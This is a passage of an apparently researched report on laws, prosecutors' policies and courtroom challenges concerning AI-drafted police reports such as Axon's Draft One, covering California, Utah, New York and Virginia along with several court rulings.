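Senate Bill 524, by Jesse Arreguín, a Democrat from Oakland, passed the California Senate 28 to 10, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Arreguín welcomed the time AI could save officers. But he was concerned that AI systems hallucinate and that a police report can help decide whether somebody goes to jail, according to the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*.

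The table sets the provisions of California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* against what Draft One offered in May 2026.

| Subject | What the law requires | What Draft One does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The report names every AI program used and carries a fixed sentence disclosing AI, on each page or in the text | Adds a header or footer if the department turns it on, which the officer can delete |
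| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | Makes the officer type their name under a statement that the department can reword |
| First draft | The department keeps it as long as the official report | Saves it if the department turns on retention |
| Status of the draft | Only the official report counts as the officer's statement | Labels saved drafts as AI-generated |
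| Audit trail | The department keeps a record of who used the AI and which footage they used, as long as the official report | Logs both |
| Vendor's use of data | The vendor may use police data only for the department's purposes or under a court order, but may access it to fix or improve the system | Axon runs its comparison program only with departments that volunteer |

Draft One can meet these requirements, but not with its default settings. The retention setting is off by default. The standard footer repeats Axon's acknowledgment, which mentions Draft One but does not include California's sentence: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." In that acknowledgment, the officer vouches only for their own recollection, not for the truth of the facts. A department in California therefore has to change at least three settings and make sure officers leave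 the notice in.

The statute lets a department place the notice once "within the body of the text" instead of on every page, as long as readers can readily see which program the officer used. A single notice is easier for software that produces only the narrative, but a lawyer who receives a few pages of a long report could miss it. Press accounts have made the rule sound stricter. KVPR (2025), a public radio station in central California, reported that the notice must appear at the bottom of every page, and Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* also described it as required on every page.

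The clause on the status of drafts protects officers. Suppose Lowe corrects "the driver did not object" to "the driver shrugged". Without the clause, a lawyer might use the two versions to suggest that Lowe had changed her story. Under the clause, the first version was never her statement. The clause also weakens the case for destroying drafts, since a saved draft can no longer count as something the officer said. However, an officer who signs a draft unchanged makes every word of it her own statement.

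The law defines the first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". A draft that includes an officer's typed notes does not fit that definition neatly, so a department could argue that it need not keep such a draft. The stronger reading is that the software wrote the text regardless of what went into it, and departments would be prudent to keep all of these drafts. The law does not require departments to keep the notes.

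Section 13663 also doesn't require keeping the edits, the model version or the vendor's instructions. Of the seven items in a complete record, it guarantees the original draft and the identity of the footage, in addition to the report. Those are enough to show what the software wrote and what the officer changed, but often not why the software wrote it.

The law defines AI narrowly, as systems that draft narratives from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, a law firm's guide to the rules, notes that they do not cover every use of AI. They may not cover an officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and pastes the answer into a report. They also may not cover an officer who uses Draft One on a shop's security video or a recorded phone call, which the software allows. In both cases the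 finished report would look the same as one the law covers.

### Compliance in California

When Newsom signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply as it then worked. Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save each first draft themselves, or police would have to stop using the software. Axon changed the product, and the promised release came about two months after the signature. EFF had published its report three months before the signature, so the law seems to have quickly achieved what public criticism had not.

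It is much less clear whether departments have complied. Fresno's police were among those preparing for the law in October 2025, and EFF promised to monitor compliance, but there is no public count of the departments that have turned on retention. Section 13663 sets no penalty for departments that haven't and doesn't assign anyone to check.

Axon's log for each agency records when an administrator changes the retention setting, so residents could file a public records request with each department for that entry, which would show whether the department turned the setting on by January 1, 2026. However, some agencies have told EFF that their Draft One settings are exempt from disclosure, and they might refuse this request on the same ground.

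The disclosure notice may be easier to check because it appears on the report, but it was not always available at first. In Campbell, for example, the department began using Draft One before Axon's engineers had finished the disclosure feature, although the Santa Clara County district attorney had suggested a disclosure on every Draft One report. The records supervisor told staff they might notice a significant difference in the format of narratives and asked them to pass on any comments from prosecutors.

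### Utah's 2025 law and its failed sequel

Utah acted before California. Its Senate Bill 180 took effect on May 7, 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that state senator Stephanie Pitcher, a former prosecutor, told a committee she knew of no department in the state using the technology when she began thinking about the bill in the summer of 2024. By the time of the hearing, the newspaper found, departments disagreed about whether to use it.

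Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires any report written wholly or partly with generative AI to contain a disclaimer, and its author to certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. Every law enforcement agency must also have a policy that names the AI tools its employees may use, states the tasks they may use them for, and warns them that breaking the policy can lead to discipline.

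Utah's law is broader than California's in one respect, since it covers any police report or other law enforcement record that contains AI-generated content, whatever the source. An officer who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report has to disclose it, and a detective who files an AI summary of an interview probably does too. But the law does not require departments to keep drafts or an audit trail, so a defendant can learn that AI helped write a report and have no way to find out what it wrote.

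In 2026 Pitcher proposed a bill that went further, covering the settings that departments choose. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each agency post its AI policy online and list the safeguards in its software. For each safeguard, the agency would have had to say whether it required officers to use it, didn't use it, or let officers turn it off. Agencies would have had 30 days to update the page after any change. The bill's examples of safeguards closely match the controls in Draft One, including the planted errors. The bill would have ended the practice of treating these settings as secret in Utah.

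An agency's failure to comply with the bill would not have barred the software or any evidence made with it. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but it failed on March 6, 2026, when the House struck its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

### Bills in New York and Virginia

New York's proposed Assembly Bill 9253-A is stronger than either law now in force. It would combine Utah's disclaimer and certification with California's requirement to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. It would also require the author to identify which content the AI generated, "where technically feasible".

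If that worked, a judge could see on the page what a Californian lawyer can learn only by obtaining the draft and comparing it with the final report. It would be hard to do well, because when Lowe changes a few words in a sentence that the software wrote, the result is partly hers, and marking the whole sentence as AI-written would be as misleading as leaving it unmarked. Software that tracked every change could mark individual words, but Draft One does not keep the edit history this would require.

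Under the bill, the attorney general would also write a model policy and could sue agencies, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses. Residents could sue over missing policies and public disclosures after giving 90 days' notice. People under arrest would learn which investigative AI tools the police had used, and later uses would be disclosed within 20 days.

A Senate bill on the same subject was in committee as of May 2026 (LegiList, *S 10425*, 2026). Lawmakers were still considering the rules on November 30, when defense attorneys warned that undisclosed AI could threaten civil rights (Wooten, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

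Virginia legislators introduced several bills in 2026. One, from Delegates Clark and Maldonado, would require police to disclose their use of AI, including report-writing software (Virginia General Assembly, 2026). BillTrack50's summary of what appears to be the same bill describes a note in the police report, which police would give to the prosecutor and the defendant.

The other Virginia bills dealt with police AI more generally:

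- House Bill 1170 would have had a state agency write a model policy. A House committee tabled it 21 to 1 on February 2, according to VPAP's *HB1170* (2026).
- House Bill 1261 would have created a statewide framework for police use of generative AI. LegiList's *HB 1261* (2026) records no action after the same date.
- House Bill 1295 would have made agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. It also stopped on February 2, according to LegiList's *HB 1295* (2026).

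Some states regulate police AI without specifically addressing report drafting. CNA (2026), a research organization, compared the rules in California, Texas, Colorado and Utah. Texas requires agencies to disclose their AI systems and to notify people affected by automated decisions, who can ask for a human review. An AI draft probably falls outside the rule on automated decisions, because an officer signs the report and a person decides whether to make an arrest. Colorado requires annual impact assessments for high-risk systems and prohibits some uses. An assessment might show how often drafts contain errors, but a defendant would not learn from it whether AI had written the report in their case.

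### States without rules

At the end of 2025, EFF counted only two states with laws on AI-written police reports, Utah and California. In most other states, each department decides whether to keep drafts and whether to tell anyone that it uses AI.

In New Jersey, officers in Mount Holly and Eastampton were drafting incident reports with AI by September 2026, while other departments were waiting for regulations and for proof that the software works (News From The States, *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations*, 2026). Wyoming's departments are making their own rules, such as those planned for Evanston's policy manual. But a manual binds only one department, and its chief can rewrite it at any time.

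Prosecutors sometimes fill gaps in the disclosure rules. In November 2026 the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes cases in and around Phoenix, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in their narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

Older laws may also apply. Most states have rules on how long agencies must keep public records, and EFF considered it unclear whether products like Draft One violate those rules. The answer could depend on whether an AI draft is a record in its own right, as EFF believes, or disposable working text, as Axon's comparison with a word processor implies.

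A police department in a state without rules can still keep its drafts, because the retention setting that Axon built after California's law is available across the United States, but someone in the department has to know the setting exists and turn it on.

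## How prosecutors decide whether to accept these reports

Prosecutors usually can't choose police software or its settings, but they can refuse to build a case on an AI-drafted report. The offices that have taken a public position differ widely.

| Position | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the reports | King County, Washington, which includes Seattle | The office told police in September 2024 that it would not accept them |
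| Accept them with disclosure | Maricopa County, Arizona | The office sent police suggested wording in November 2026 |
| Limit them to minor cases | Oklahoma City | Prosecutors advised care with high-stakes cases, and police kept the software out of all arrests |
| Leave the decision to police | Wayne County, Michigan | The prosecutor warned police chiefs about errors in September 2026 |

Kym Worthy's advice to police in Wayne County was to "be cautious", as Jones reported, which leaves the decision to each chief.

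Mary Moriarty, the county attorney in Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, got much the same result as a ban by raising her concerns with police. She told Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors, that police had assured her office they would not use AI to write reports. This assurance works only if police tell the office when they change their minds.

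In its June 2025 brief, Fair and Just Prosecution concluded that the risks of AI-drafted police reports far outweighed the benefits. It advised prosecutors to find out whether local police used AI to draft reports and, if so, either refuse them or set safeguards. It also said there was no way to know how most offices had responded, so many may have no policy.

### The King County memo

After a few agencies asked whether they could use Draft One or ChatGPT, Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, sent a memo to the county's police chiefs and sheriff on September 25, 2024. "All reports must be produced entirely by the authoring officer," he wrote. His office was the first in the country to publicly announce that it would not accept AI-drafted reports. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, obtained the memo through a public records request and published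 it in full.

Clark acknowledged that reports take a long time to write and that some departments were very short of staff. He objected to public chatbots such as ChatGPT on privacy grounds. Police must keep some criminal justice information confidential, and he wrote that these programs learn from what users type and may pass it on. Draft One met the privacy rules, but he thought it could still harm officers and their cases.

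Clark gave one example, an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He did not explain how the error arose, but a model reading the transcript could easily assume that someone named over the police radio was present. A defense lawyer who wanted to question that officer would soon learn that the officer had been somewhere else.

Clark then described what could happen at trial. The officer has certified the report under penalty of perjury and testifies that it is accurate, but the defense shows that it isn't. The officer blames the AI, and nobody can confirm this because Draft One has not kept its draft. Clark wrote that the consequences would be "devastating for the case, the community and the officer".

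Noah Spitzer-Williams, Axon's senior product manager for Draft One, replied that the software drafts "strictly from the audio transcript" and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. But a draft that strictly follows the transcript can still misplace an officer whose name came over the radio, as in Clark's example, and Clark had already argued that officers working to a deadline would miss errors this small.

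EFF (2024) called the policy well reasoned and urged other local agencies to be skeptical too. WASPC (2024), the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, reprinted the memo for its members without endorsing or opposing it. It also sent them an AI directive from police in Fife, a city in neighboring Pierce County, where Clark's policy does not apply.

### Whether the refusal still stands

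Clark described the refusal as a decision "for now" and hoped the reports would soon become reliable. His office's spokesperson, Casey McNerthney, confirmed the ban in Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), and the office restated it in the June 2025 brief. There is no public sign that the office had lifted the ban by December 2026. Some of Clark's objections are weaker now because Axon has changed the software.

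| Clark's objection to Draft One in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It does not keep its draft | It can, if the department turns on the setting |
| It does not show what the officer changed | Anyone who has the saved draft can compare it with the report |
| It does not track its error rate | Axon studies corrections for departments that volunteer, but there is no public error rate |
| It alone decides which speech is unintelligible | This is still true, though it flags recordings with poor sound |
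| Officers will miss small errors | This is still likely, since the optional controls do not test for plausible mistakes |

An office that refused these reports mainly because of the missing drafts could now accept them from departments that keep drafts. Clark's concern about errors that officers miss is harder to resolve, because a saved draft helps establish who made an error only after someone has found it.

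A refusal is also hard to enforce. Experienced supervisors could not tell which reports officers had written with Draft One, and prosecutors probably can't either. The scope of the ban can be unclear too. Clark's memo covers case narratives produced "with the assistance of AI", which on a strict reading includes one that an officer wrote alone and then ran through Grammarly, a writing assistant. In August 2024 a complaint alleged that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly for emails and internal reports. The city's police watchdog cleared the sergeant but urged the department to write an AI policy, since it had none of its own.

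### How one false sentence affects later cases

Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to tell the defense about facts that undermine a police witness's credibility. Many offices track these officers on a "Brady list", named after the Supreme Court case *Brady v. Maryland*. King County's list includes officers who have made untrue statements or whose testimony the courts can't rely on, according to Fair and Just Prosecution.

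Suppose Officer Lowe finds drugs in the bag and testifies that her report is accurate, including the sentence saying the driver "changed his account" about drinking. The defense lawyer plays the recording, and the jury hears that the two answers came from different people. The prosecutor's witness has now sworn to something false.

Fair and Just Prosecution warns that the office may have to flag Lowe as an unreliable witness and disclose the error to defendants in her future cases, even if it was unintentional. A year later, a man she arrested for burglary could receive a notice about the traffic stop, even though she wrote the burglary report herself. If the judge allowed it, his lawyer could ask her about the error in front of the jury. Prosecutors might also hesitate to charge cases that depend on her word alone.

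Clark feared that officers would be unable to show that such an error was an oversight and not a lie. A saved draft would give Lowe evidence that the software wrote the sentence. It would also show that she missed the error even though she signed a statement that she had reviewed the report in detail. But an officer can recover from carelessness much more easily than from dishonesty, so officers have a strong reason to want their departments to keep drafts.

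Prosecutors also have more reason than any single officer to worry about rare errors. Suppose an officer signs five AI-drafted reports a week for 50 weeks a year, or 1,250 reports in five years, and that one report in 5,000 contains a false statement that somebody later exposes. The officer's chance of at least one exposed error over the five years is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,250 = 0.22

Most officers would never have a problem and could reasonably consider the software safe. But a prosecutor's office that takes cases from 1,000 such officers should expect about 250 exposed errors in the same period, and each could affect an officer's later cases.

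These numbers are invented, and officers also make mistakes in reports they write themselves. The argument for refusing AI-drafted reports therefore holds only if AI adds more exposed errors than it prevents, which nobody has measured.

False details can also damage the prosecution's own case. Fair and Just Prosecution gives the example of an officer who sees drugs on top of a glove compartment during a lawful stop, but the AI's report says they were inside it. A judge relying on the report could rule a lawful search illegal. In another of its examples, a car's owner refuses a search and a passenger urges the owner to agree, but the report says the owner consented. That error hides the possibility that the search was unlawful.

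### The case for accepting the reports

The top prosecutor in Kane County, Illinois, expressed support for AI-generated reports to the Daily Herald, saying they let police present evidence "more efficiently". Prosecutors read many reports a day, and when one is confusing, they may have to send the officer questions and wait for answers. According to Fortune (2024), the Oklahoma City sergeant whose draft included the forgotten car color said it flowed better and called it "a better report than I could have ever written".

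Axon's blind study somewhat supports the claim about clarity, but it did not test accuracy. Fewer incoherent reports would help a prosecutor's office even if the average report hardly improved.

Supporters also point out that the officer remains responsible for the report and that the video is available if anyone doubts it. Before body cameras, a dispute often came down to the officer's word against the defendant's. The video gives prosecutors a better check, but only if someone watches it.

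Axon has made this case directly to prosecutors. After launching Draft One, it held webinars for prosecutors and police around the country, according to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon's Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*. In the recordings, prosecutors express both hopes and concerns about the software. Axon has a commercial reason to do this, since a police department gains little from software whose reports the local prosecutor will not accept. King County's prosecutors also met with Axon, but Clark wrote that the company had not addressed their concerns.

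A clear report can still be one-sided. The COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community policing office, describes an Oklahoma City draft that included a victim's words but none from the person the victim was dealing with, who spoke no English. In a dispute between neighbors, such a report could look consistent to a prosecutor because the software had left out the words of the only person who might have contradicted it.

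Fair and Just Prosecution argues that the effort of writing a report discourages officers from filing trivial ones, and that making reports easier to write could overwhelm prosecutors' offices. The Manchester trial found no time saving, so this may not have happened yet, but it would be more likely if the software became as fast as Axon promises.

### Maricopa County's disclosure wording

On November 10, 2026, Tom Van Dorn, the law enforcement liaison for the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, emailed police agencies a template for disclosing AI use. He acknowledged that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges expected in a disclosure, according to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

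Focal News links the email to two rulings by Daniel Fenzel, a county court commissioner, although police made the arrest in one case two days after the email's date. In the other, a state trooper had disclosed using Truleo to help write his report on a suspected drunk driver. Henderson (2026) reports in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that Fenzel could not tell how much of the narrative the AI had written, found no probable cause and released the suspect.

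Van Dorn's template addresses Fenzel's question by having the officer declare that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity. The officer also states that every fact came from their own investigation and that they remain fully responsible for the report.

This wording suits an officer who writes a report and then asks a program to tidy it, but it does not suit Draft One, which selects facts from the transcript and writes the narrative before the officer has written anything. Police in Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, have used Draft One since the fall of 2025. If Lowe signed the template after using Draft One, the disclosure would be false, and a defense lawyer could use it to attack her credibility. A more accurate statement would be that the software wrote the first draft from the recording's audio and the officer then corrected it.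 If the department also attached the saved draft, a judge could see how much the officer had changed.

### Who controls police technology

In most states, voters elect the local prosecutor, while police chiefs answer to a mayor, city manager or council. The prosecutor therefore has no say in what the police buy and can only refuse the resulting reports or cases. A prosecutor who refuses a report may have to drop a sound case because of how the officer wrote it, or delay the case until the officer writes another.

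New Jersey prosecutors have more control. County prosecutors supervise the local police, and the state's attorney general can issue directives that bind every police department, so a single directive could allow, limit or ban AI drafting statewide. Even so, the police in Mount Holly and Eastampton did not wait for regulations.

Timing probably explains some of the differences between offices. The agencies that wrote to King County were asking about "proposed use", so Clark could refuse before they depended on the software. By the time Van Dorn sent his email, Gilbert's officers had been using Draft One for about a year and state troopers were using a different product. A ban then would have forced those agencies to change their routines and raised questions about reports already in prosecutors' files.

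Police have strong reasons not to wait for prosecutors to decide. East Palo Alto's chief told KQED he was eight officers short. Techdirt's *Prosecutors In Washington State Tell Cops They’d Better Not Be Using AI* (2024) argues that adding AI to Axon's other services makes the company nearly impossible to replace quickly. A prosecutor who objects after the purchase is asking the department to give up something it has already paid for.

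Late objections also leave open what to do about older reports. If the police can't identify which ones began as AI drafts, a prosecutor's office can apply a disclosure rule to new cases, but it may have no reliable way to tell defendants in earlier cases that AI helped write the reports against them.

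## Defense challenges in court

Defendants who never learn that software drafted the report against them can still dispute its facts, but they won't know to ask for the software's draft. Even when defendants are told, their options depend on the stage of the case. The strongest protections apply at trial, and few cases get that far.

Suppose Officer Lowe corrects the driver's sex, fills in the placeholders, adds the smell of alcohol and leaves the other sentences unchanged. Lowe searches the bag, finds pills and arrests the driver for drunk driving and drug possession. Lowe's signed report says that the driver admitted to two beers, changed her account and did not object to the search.

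### Probable cause

A judge normally has to rule on probable cause within 48 hours of a warrantless arrest, usually based on the officer's sworn statement and without a hearing. The statement can repeat what other people told the officer, and the defense has no right to question anyone. In Lowe's case, the judge would read about the smell, the two beers and the changed story, and would almost certainly find probable cause.

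The defense can challenge the paperwork later, but the standard is demanding. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a case about a search warrant, the Supreme Court held that a defendant can get a hearing by making a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. A careless mistake isn't enough, and the false statement must also have been necessary to the finding of probable cause.

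That rule fits AI errors poorly because usually nobody intended them. Lowe overlooked the changed story rather than inventing it, and a judge would probably call that negligence. The defense's best evidence of recklessness might be the audit log, if it showed that she regularly signed long drafts within seconds.

### Ferguson's "generative suspicion"

The law lets police stop, search and arrest people only when they can state facts that justify it. In his 2025 law review article, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Andrew Ferguson worries that software will now supply or reshape those facts.

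Mary Fan, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, highlights his concern that the software may change the story in ways that matter legally. For example, if an officer orders a driver out of the car and only then smells alcohol, a draft that mentions the smell first makes it look like a reason for the order. A stock detail could also hide a lack of probable cause.

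Ferguson agrees with Fair and Just Prosecution that tedious paperwork restrains police, and he argues that it discourages marginal arrests. This is the weaker part of his case, because tedium also discourages justified arrests.

Fan objects that officers were pasting stock wording into reports long before AI, and Ferguson accepts that many did. But defense lawyers can challenge pasted language by collecting an officer's old reports and showing a jury the same sentence in 30 of them. A language model varies its wording, so a detail it routinely adds is harder to expose that way.

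His argument that officers should have to justify their actions in their own words holds up better. Kate Chatfield, who directs the California Public Defenders Association, made a related point in a statement released by Senator Jesse Arreguín's office. She said that police narratives too often become "the default truth" and that everyone in the legal system deserves to know who wrote them.

Criminal Legal News, a magazine on criminal law, advises defense lawyers to presume that any narrative written or edited with AI is unreliable until they have traced each factual claim to its source. This is a sensible practice, but it is not a legal presumption.

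### The Arizona ruling

A court in Phoenix came closest to that position in the fall of 2026. A state trooper stopped a driver on Interstate 10 shortly after midnight on October 29. According to Henderson, the trooper reported smelling alcohol and said the car was going more than 100 mph and failed to stay in its lane. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper also reported open containers in the car and "six out of six" signs of intoxication in roadside tests.

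The case appeared strong, but the statement ended with a note that Truleo AI had assisted with the report and that its facts came solely from the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, in whole or in part. He concluded that he could not determine probable cause "at this time" and released the driver, but said the case could still go forward. The driver missed his next court date, on November 12.

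Fenzel had a reasonable concern. A common roadside eye test has exactly six cues, so "six out of six" would have appeared in many of the drunk-driving reports a model was trained on. A judge who has only the written report can't tell whether the trooper counted the cues or the software supplied a common phrase.

However, the trooper had also vouched for the facts, and probable cause depends on whether they are true, not on who typed them. Asking the trooper to confirm the main observations under oath would have answered the question without releasing anyone. A lawyer for the trooper's department told ABC News that its policy requires troopers to check each draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and requires a supervisor to review the report. A trooper who had followed that policy could have said so in a short supplement.

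The ruling also gives officers an incentive to hide their use of the software. The trooper disclosed it and the case stalled, whereas a trooper who used it without saying so would probably have had no trouble. Judges who want honest disclosures need to respond to them by asking for more information, and reserve their harshest response for officers who hide the software.

Fenzel also found too little information about AI's role in a domestic violence arrest by police in Gilbert, according to Focal News. His decisions do not bind other judges, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on an AI-drafted police report as of early December 2026. The nearest Arizona appellate decision came on September 30, when the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing in a manslaughter case because the judge had considered an AI-generated video of the dead victim speaking.

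### Bail and the plea

Courts often consider bail at the same early hearing, where the rules of evidence generally don't apply and the prosecutor can usually summarize the report without calling the officer. The phrase "changed her account" is especially damaging there because the judge is deciding whether to trust the driver to come back. Her lawyer may have met her minutes earlier and probably hasn't seen the video, but can ask whether AI drafted the report and whether anyone has checked it against the recording. Fenzel's rulings give that question some weight, at least in Phoenix.

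A plea offer may come quickly, and for someone in jail on a minor charge, pleading guilty can be the fastest way home. In 2012 the Supreme Court said that guilty pleas accounted for 94% of state convictions and 97% of federal convictions.

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favorable to the defense, but only if it is material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would change the outcome. This duty extends to evidence that only the police have. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence, which attacks a witness's credibility, before a guilty plea.

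That distinction matters a great deal for AI drafts, because most of what they reveal is about credibility.

| What the saved draft reveals | Example from Lowe's case | Strength of a *Brady* claim |
|---|---|---|
| The officer removed a fact that helped the driver | The draft included "nothing since", but the signed report does not | Strongest, because the fact points toward innocence |
| The officer kept an accusation that the software wrote | "Changed her account" | Weaker, and mostly about credibility, so prosecutors may be able to wait until after the plea stage |
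| The officer corrected the software | "Did not object" became "shrugged" | Weakest, because the signed report already has the better version |

Even in the strongest case, a prosecutor can reply that the driver's words are on the recording, which the defense received. Courts are often reluctant to find a *Brady* violation when the defense could have found the information itself. So watching the video is usually the most useful thing a lawyer can do before advising on a plea.

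### Getting the original draft

If a department didn't keep the AI's draft of a report, the defense can't obtain it. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing potentially useful evidence violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. When Draft One had no way to keep drafts, a department could argue that it had no choice. Departments can now turn retention on, which weakens that argument, but leaving the setting at its default still falls far short of bad faith.

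Where the draft exists, state discovery rules may help the defense more than *Brady* does. Many require prosecutors to hand over witnesses' statements whether or not they are favorable to the defense. California's law requires departments to keep the first draft but also provides that the draft is not the officer's statement. The state's discovery statute covers the statements of witnesses the prosecutor plans to call, so a prosecutor could argue that it doesn't cover the draft, a result the law's supporters may not have intended. The defense would then have to show that the draft was favorable without having read it.

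A judge should be skeptical of that argument, since requiring departments to keep drafts would serve little purpose if defendants could not see them. The defense could also ask the judge to read the draft privately and decide whether the defense can see it.

If Officer Lowe typed "smelled alcohol at her window" into Draft One's notes box, those were Lowe's own words, and they are the kind of early account that lawyers want. Some federal appeals courts require agents to keep their rough interview notes. Axon does not store the contents of the notes box, but a lawyer could argue that the same principle covers them.

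### Getting the vendor's instructions

Stanley argues that *Brady* could require prosecutors to disclose not only the draft but also Axon's customization of the model and the model's instructions and error rates. He can imagine OpenAI's computer scientists being drawn into a murder trial. Fair and Just Prosecution expects defense requests for such material and warns that many prosecutors' offices lack the resources to fight them.

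The prosecutor usually doesn't have this material, so the defense would need to subpoena the vendor, which would probably claim a trade secret. Courts have disagreed about the same conflict over software that analyzes DNA mixtures. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to order the company behind one program, TrueAllele, to give the defense its source code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the same program's code under a protective order, which limits who can see the material and how they can use it.

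Lowe's driver would have a harder time than those defendants. The DNA program's result was evidence against them, whereas the main evidence against the driver will be Lowe's testimony, the video and the pills. A judge might well tell her lawyer to question Lowe and play the recording instead. The request would be much stronger if the lawyer had found a pattern, such as several drafts from different officers that recorded silence as consent, because only the instructions and the model could explain it.

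### The suppression hearing

A suppression hearing is often the defense's first chance to question the officer. The driver asks the judge to exclude the pills, arguing that the search was illegal, and the prosecution has to prove that any consent was voluntary. If Lowe relies on "did not object", the defense lawyer can play the video and ask what the shrug meant. The process is good at correcting this kind of mistake, provided somebody has watched the video.

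Small errors can also determine who may challenge a search, because a person can usually do so only if the search invaded their own privacy. Fair and Just Prosecution gives the example of a report that places drugs in the wrong room of a shared home. In Lowe's report, the driver "stated" that the bag belonged to her cousin, although she had only said she thought it might be her cousin's. The prosecutor could use the report's wording to argue that she had no right to contest a search of the bag.

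Stanley also warns that an AI draft could give an officer a reason for a search after the fact. The legality of a search depends on what the officer knew at the time, but a camera may pick up background speech that the officer never heard. If that speech would justify the search and appears in the draft, the officer might sincerely adopt it as her own reason. The car color in Sergeant Gilmore's draft shows how easily this could happen. A lawyer should therefore ask the officer whether she heard something at the scene or first read it in the draft.

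### Hearsay, memory and impeachment at trial

The jury usually does not see the police report at trial because the report is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Prosecutors cannot use the federal exception for public records to introduce what police officers observed, and many states have a similar limit, so the prosecutor has to call Lowe to testify.

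An officer's report can shape her testimony in two ways. If she forgets a detail, she can refresh her memory with the report and then testify from memory. The defense is entitled to see the report she used in court, but not a draft she never reread. If the report doesn't bring the memory back, the prosecutor may be able to have it read aloud as a "recorded recollection". The federal rule allows this if she made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in her memory and it accurately reflects what she knew.

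The word "adopted" helps the prosecution, because Lowe adopted the software's sentences when she signed them. But the record must also reflect her own knowledge, which helps the defense. An officer who never heard the color of a car can't supply it through a recorded recollection, even if she signed a report that states it.

The defense can use the report too. If Lowe testifies that the driver slurred her words and the report doesn't mention it, the defense lawyer can ask why. Federal courts have traditionally allowed an earlier inconsistent statement made outside a formal proceeding to be used only to cast doubt on the witness. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended final approval of an amendment that would let jurors treat such statements as proof even if the witness had not been under oath. On the usual timetable, the amendment would take effect on December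 1, 2026, if the Supreme Court adopted it and Congress did not object.

That change could work against defendants as well. If Lowe listened to the recording before trial and testified that the passenger had drunk the two beers, a prosecutor could in principle offer her signed report as proof that the driver drank them. This would be a foolish tactic when the recording clearly contradicts the report, but in a case with poor audio, the software's mistake might still count as evidence after the officer had corrected it.

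California lets juries treat inconsistent statements as proof, so its rule that a draft is not the officer's statement matters more than it would in a state that does not. But the law does not make a draft inadmissible for every purpose. If Lowe added a fact, the lawyer could use the draft to show that the fact was missing and ask where it came from. The lawyer could also offer the draft to show what Lowe had in front of her when she cut "nothing since", without claiming that the words were hers. A judge might allow that, although no reported decision seems to have tested it.

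### Cross-examining the officer instead of the software

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Stanley argues that this right entitles them to examine how AI generated the evidence. The usual reply is that the officer signed the report, testifies and can be questioned about everything in it.

The reply is legally strong. The right to confront witnesses applies mainly at trial and protects defendants from the statements of people they can't question, and Lowe can be questioned. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), the Supreme Court found no violation when a witness had identified his attacker but could no longer remember seeing him, because the defense could still cross-examine him. The same reasoning would probably cover an officer who says "I don't remember, but I signed it."

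The best counterargument comes from *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which a drug expert told the jury about an absent analyst's findings. The Supreme Court held that when an expert presents an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, the jury is hearing them for their truth, so the right to confrontation can apply. A lawyer could argue that an officer does something similar when she repeats a sentence the software wrote and she never checked. But the analyst was a person the prosecution could have called. Courts generally don't treat a machine's output as a person's statement, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI because nobody can cross-examine AI.

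Cross-examining the officer is more useful for some sentences in the report than for others. Lowe can explain the smell of alcohol because she smelled it. She may not remember who drank the two beers, but the recording can settle that. Cross-examination fails when the audio is unclear and the officer remembers only what she read in the draft. She would then defend the sentence sincerely, and the lawyer would have nothing to contradict her with.

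A defense lawyer can argue to the jury that the AI wrote the report and the officer merely approved it. Fair and Just Prosecution thinks this could do serious damage if even a minor error comes to light. The argument is fairer against an officer who signed without reading than against one who checked every line, and a saved copy of the AI's draft would help a jury tell which the officer did.

The objection that software can't be cross-examined is unlikely to keep an officer's testimony out of a trial. It has much more force in cases that end in a plea, where the officer is not cross-examined at trial either.

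### The Chicago footnote

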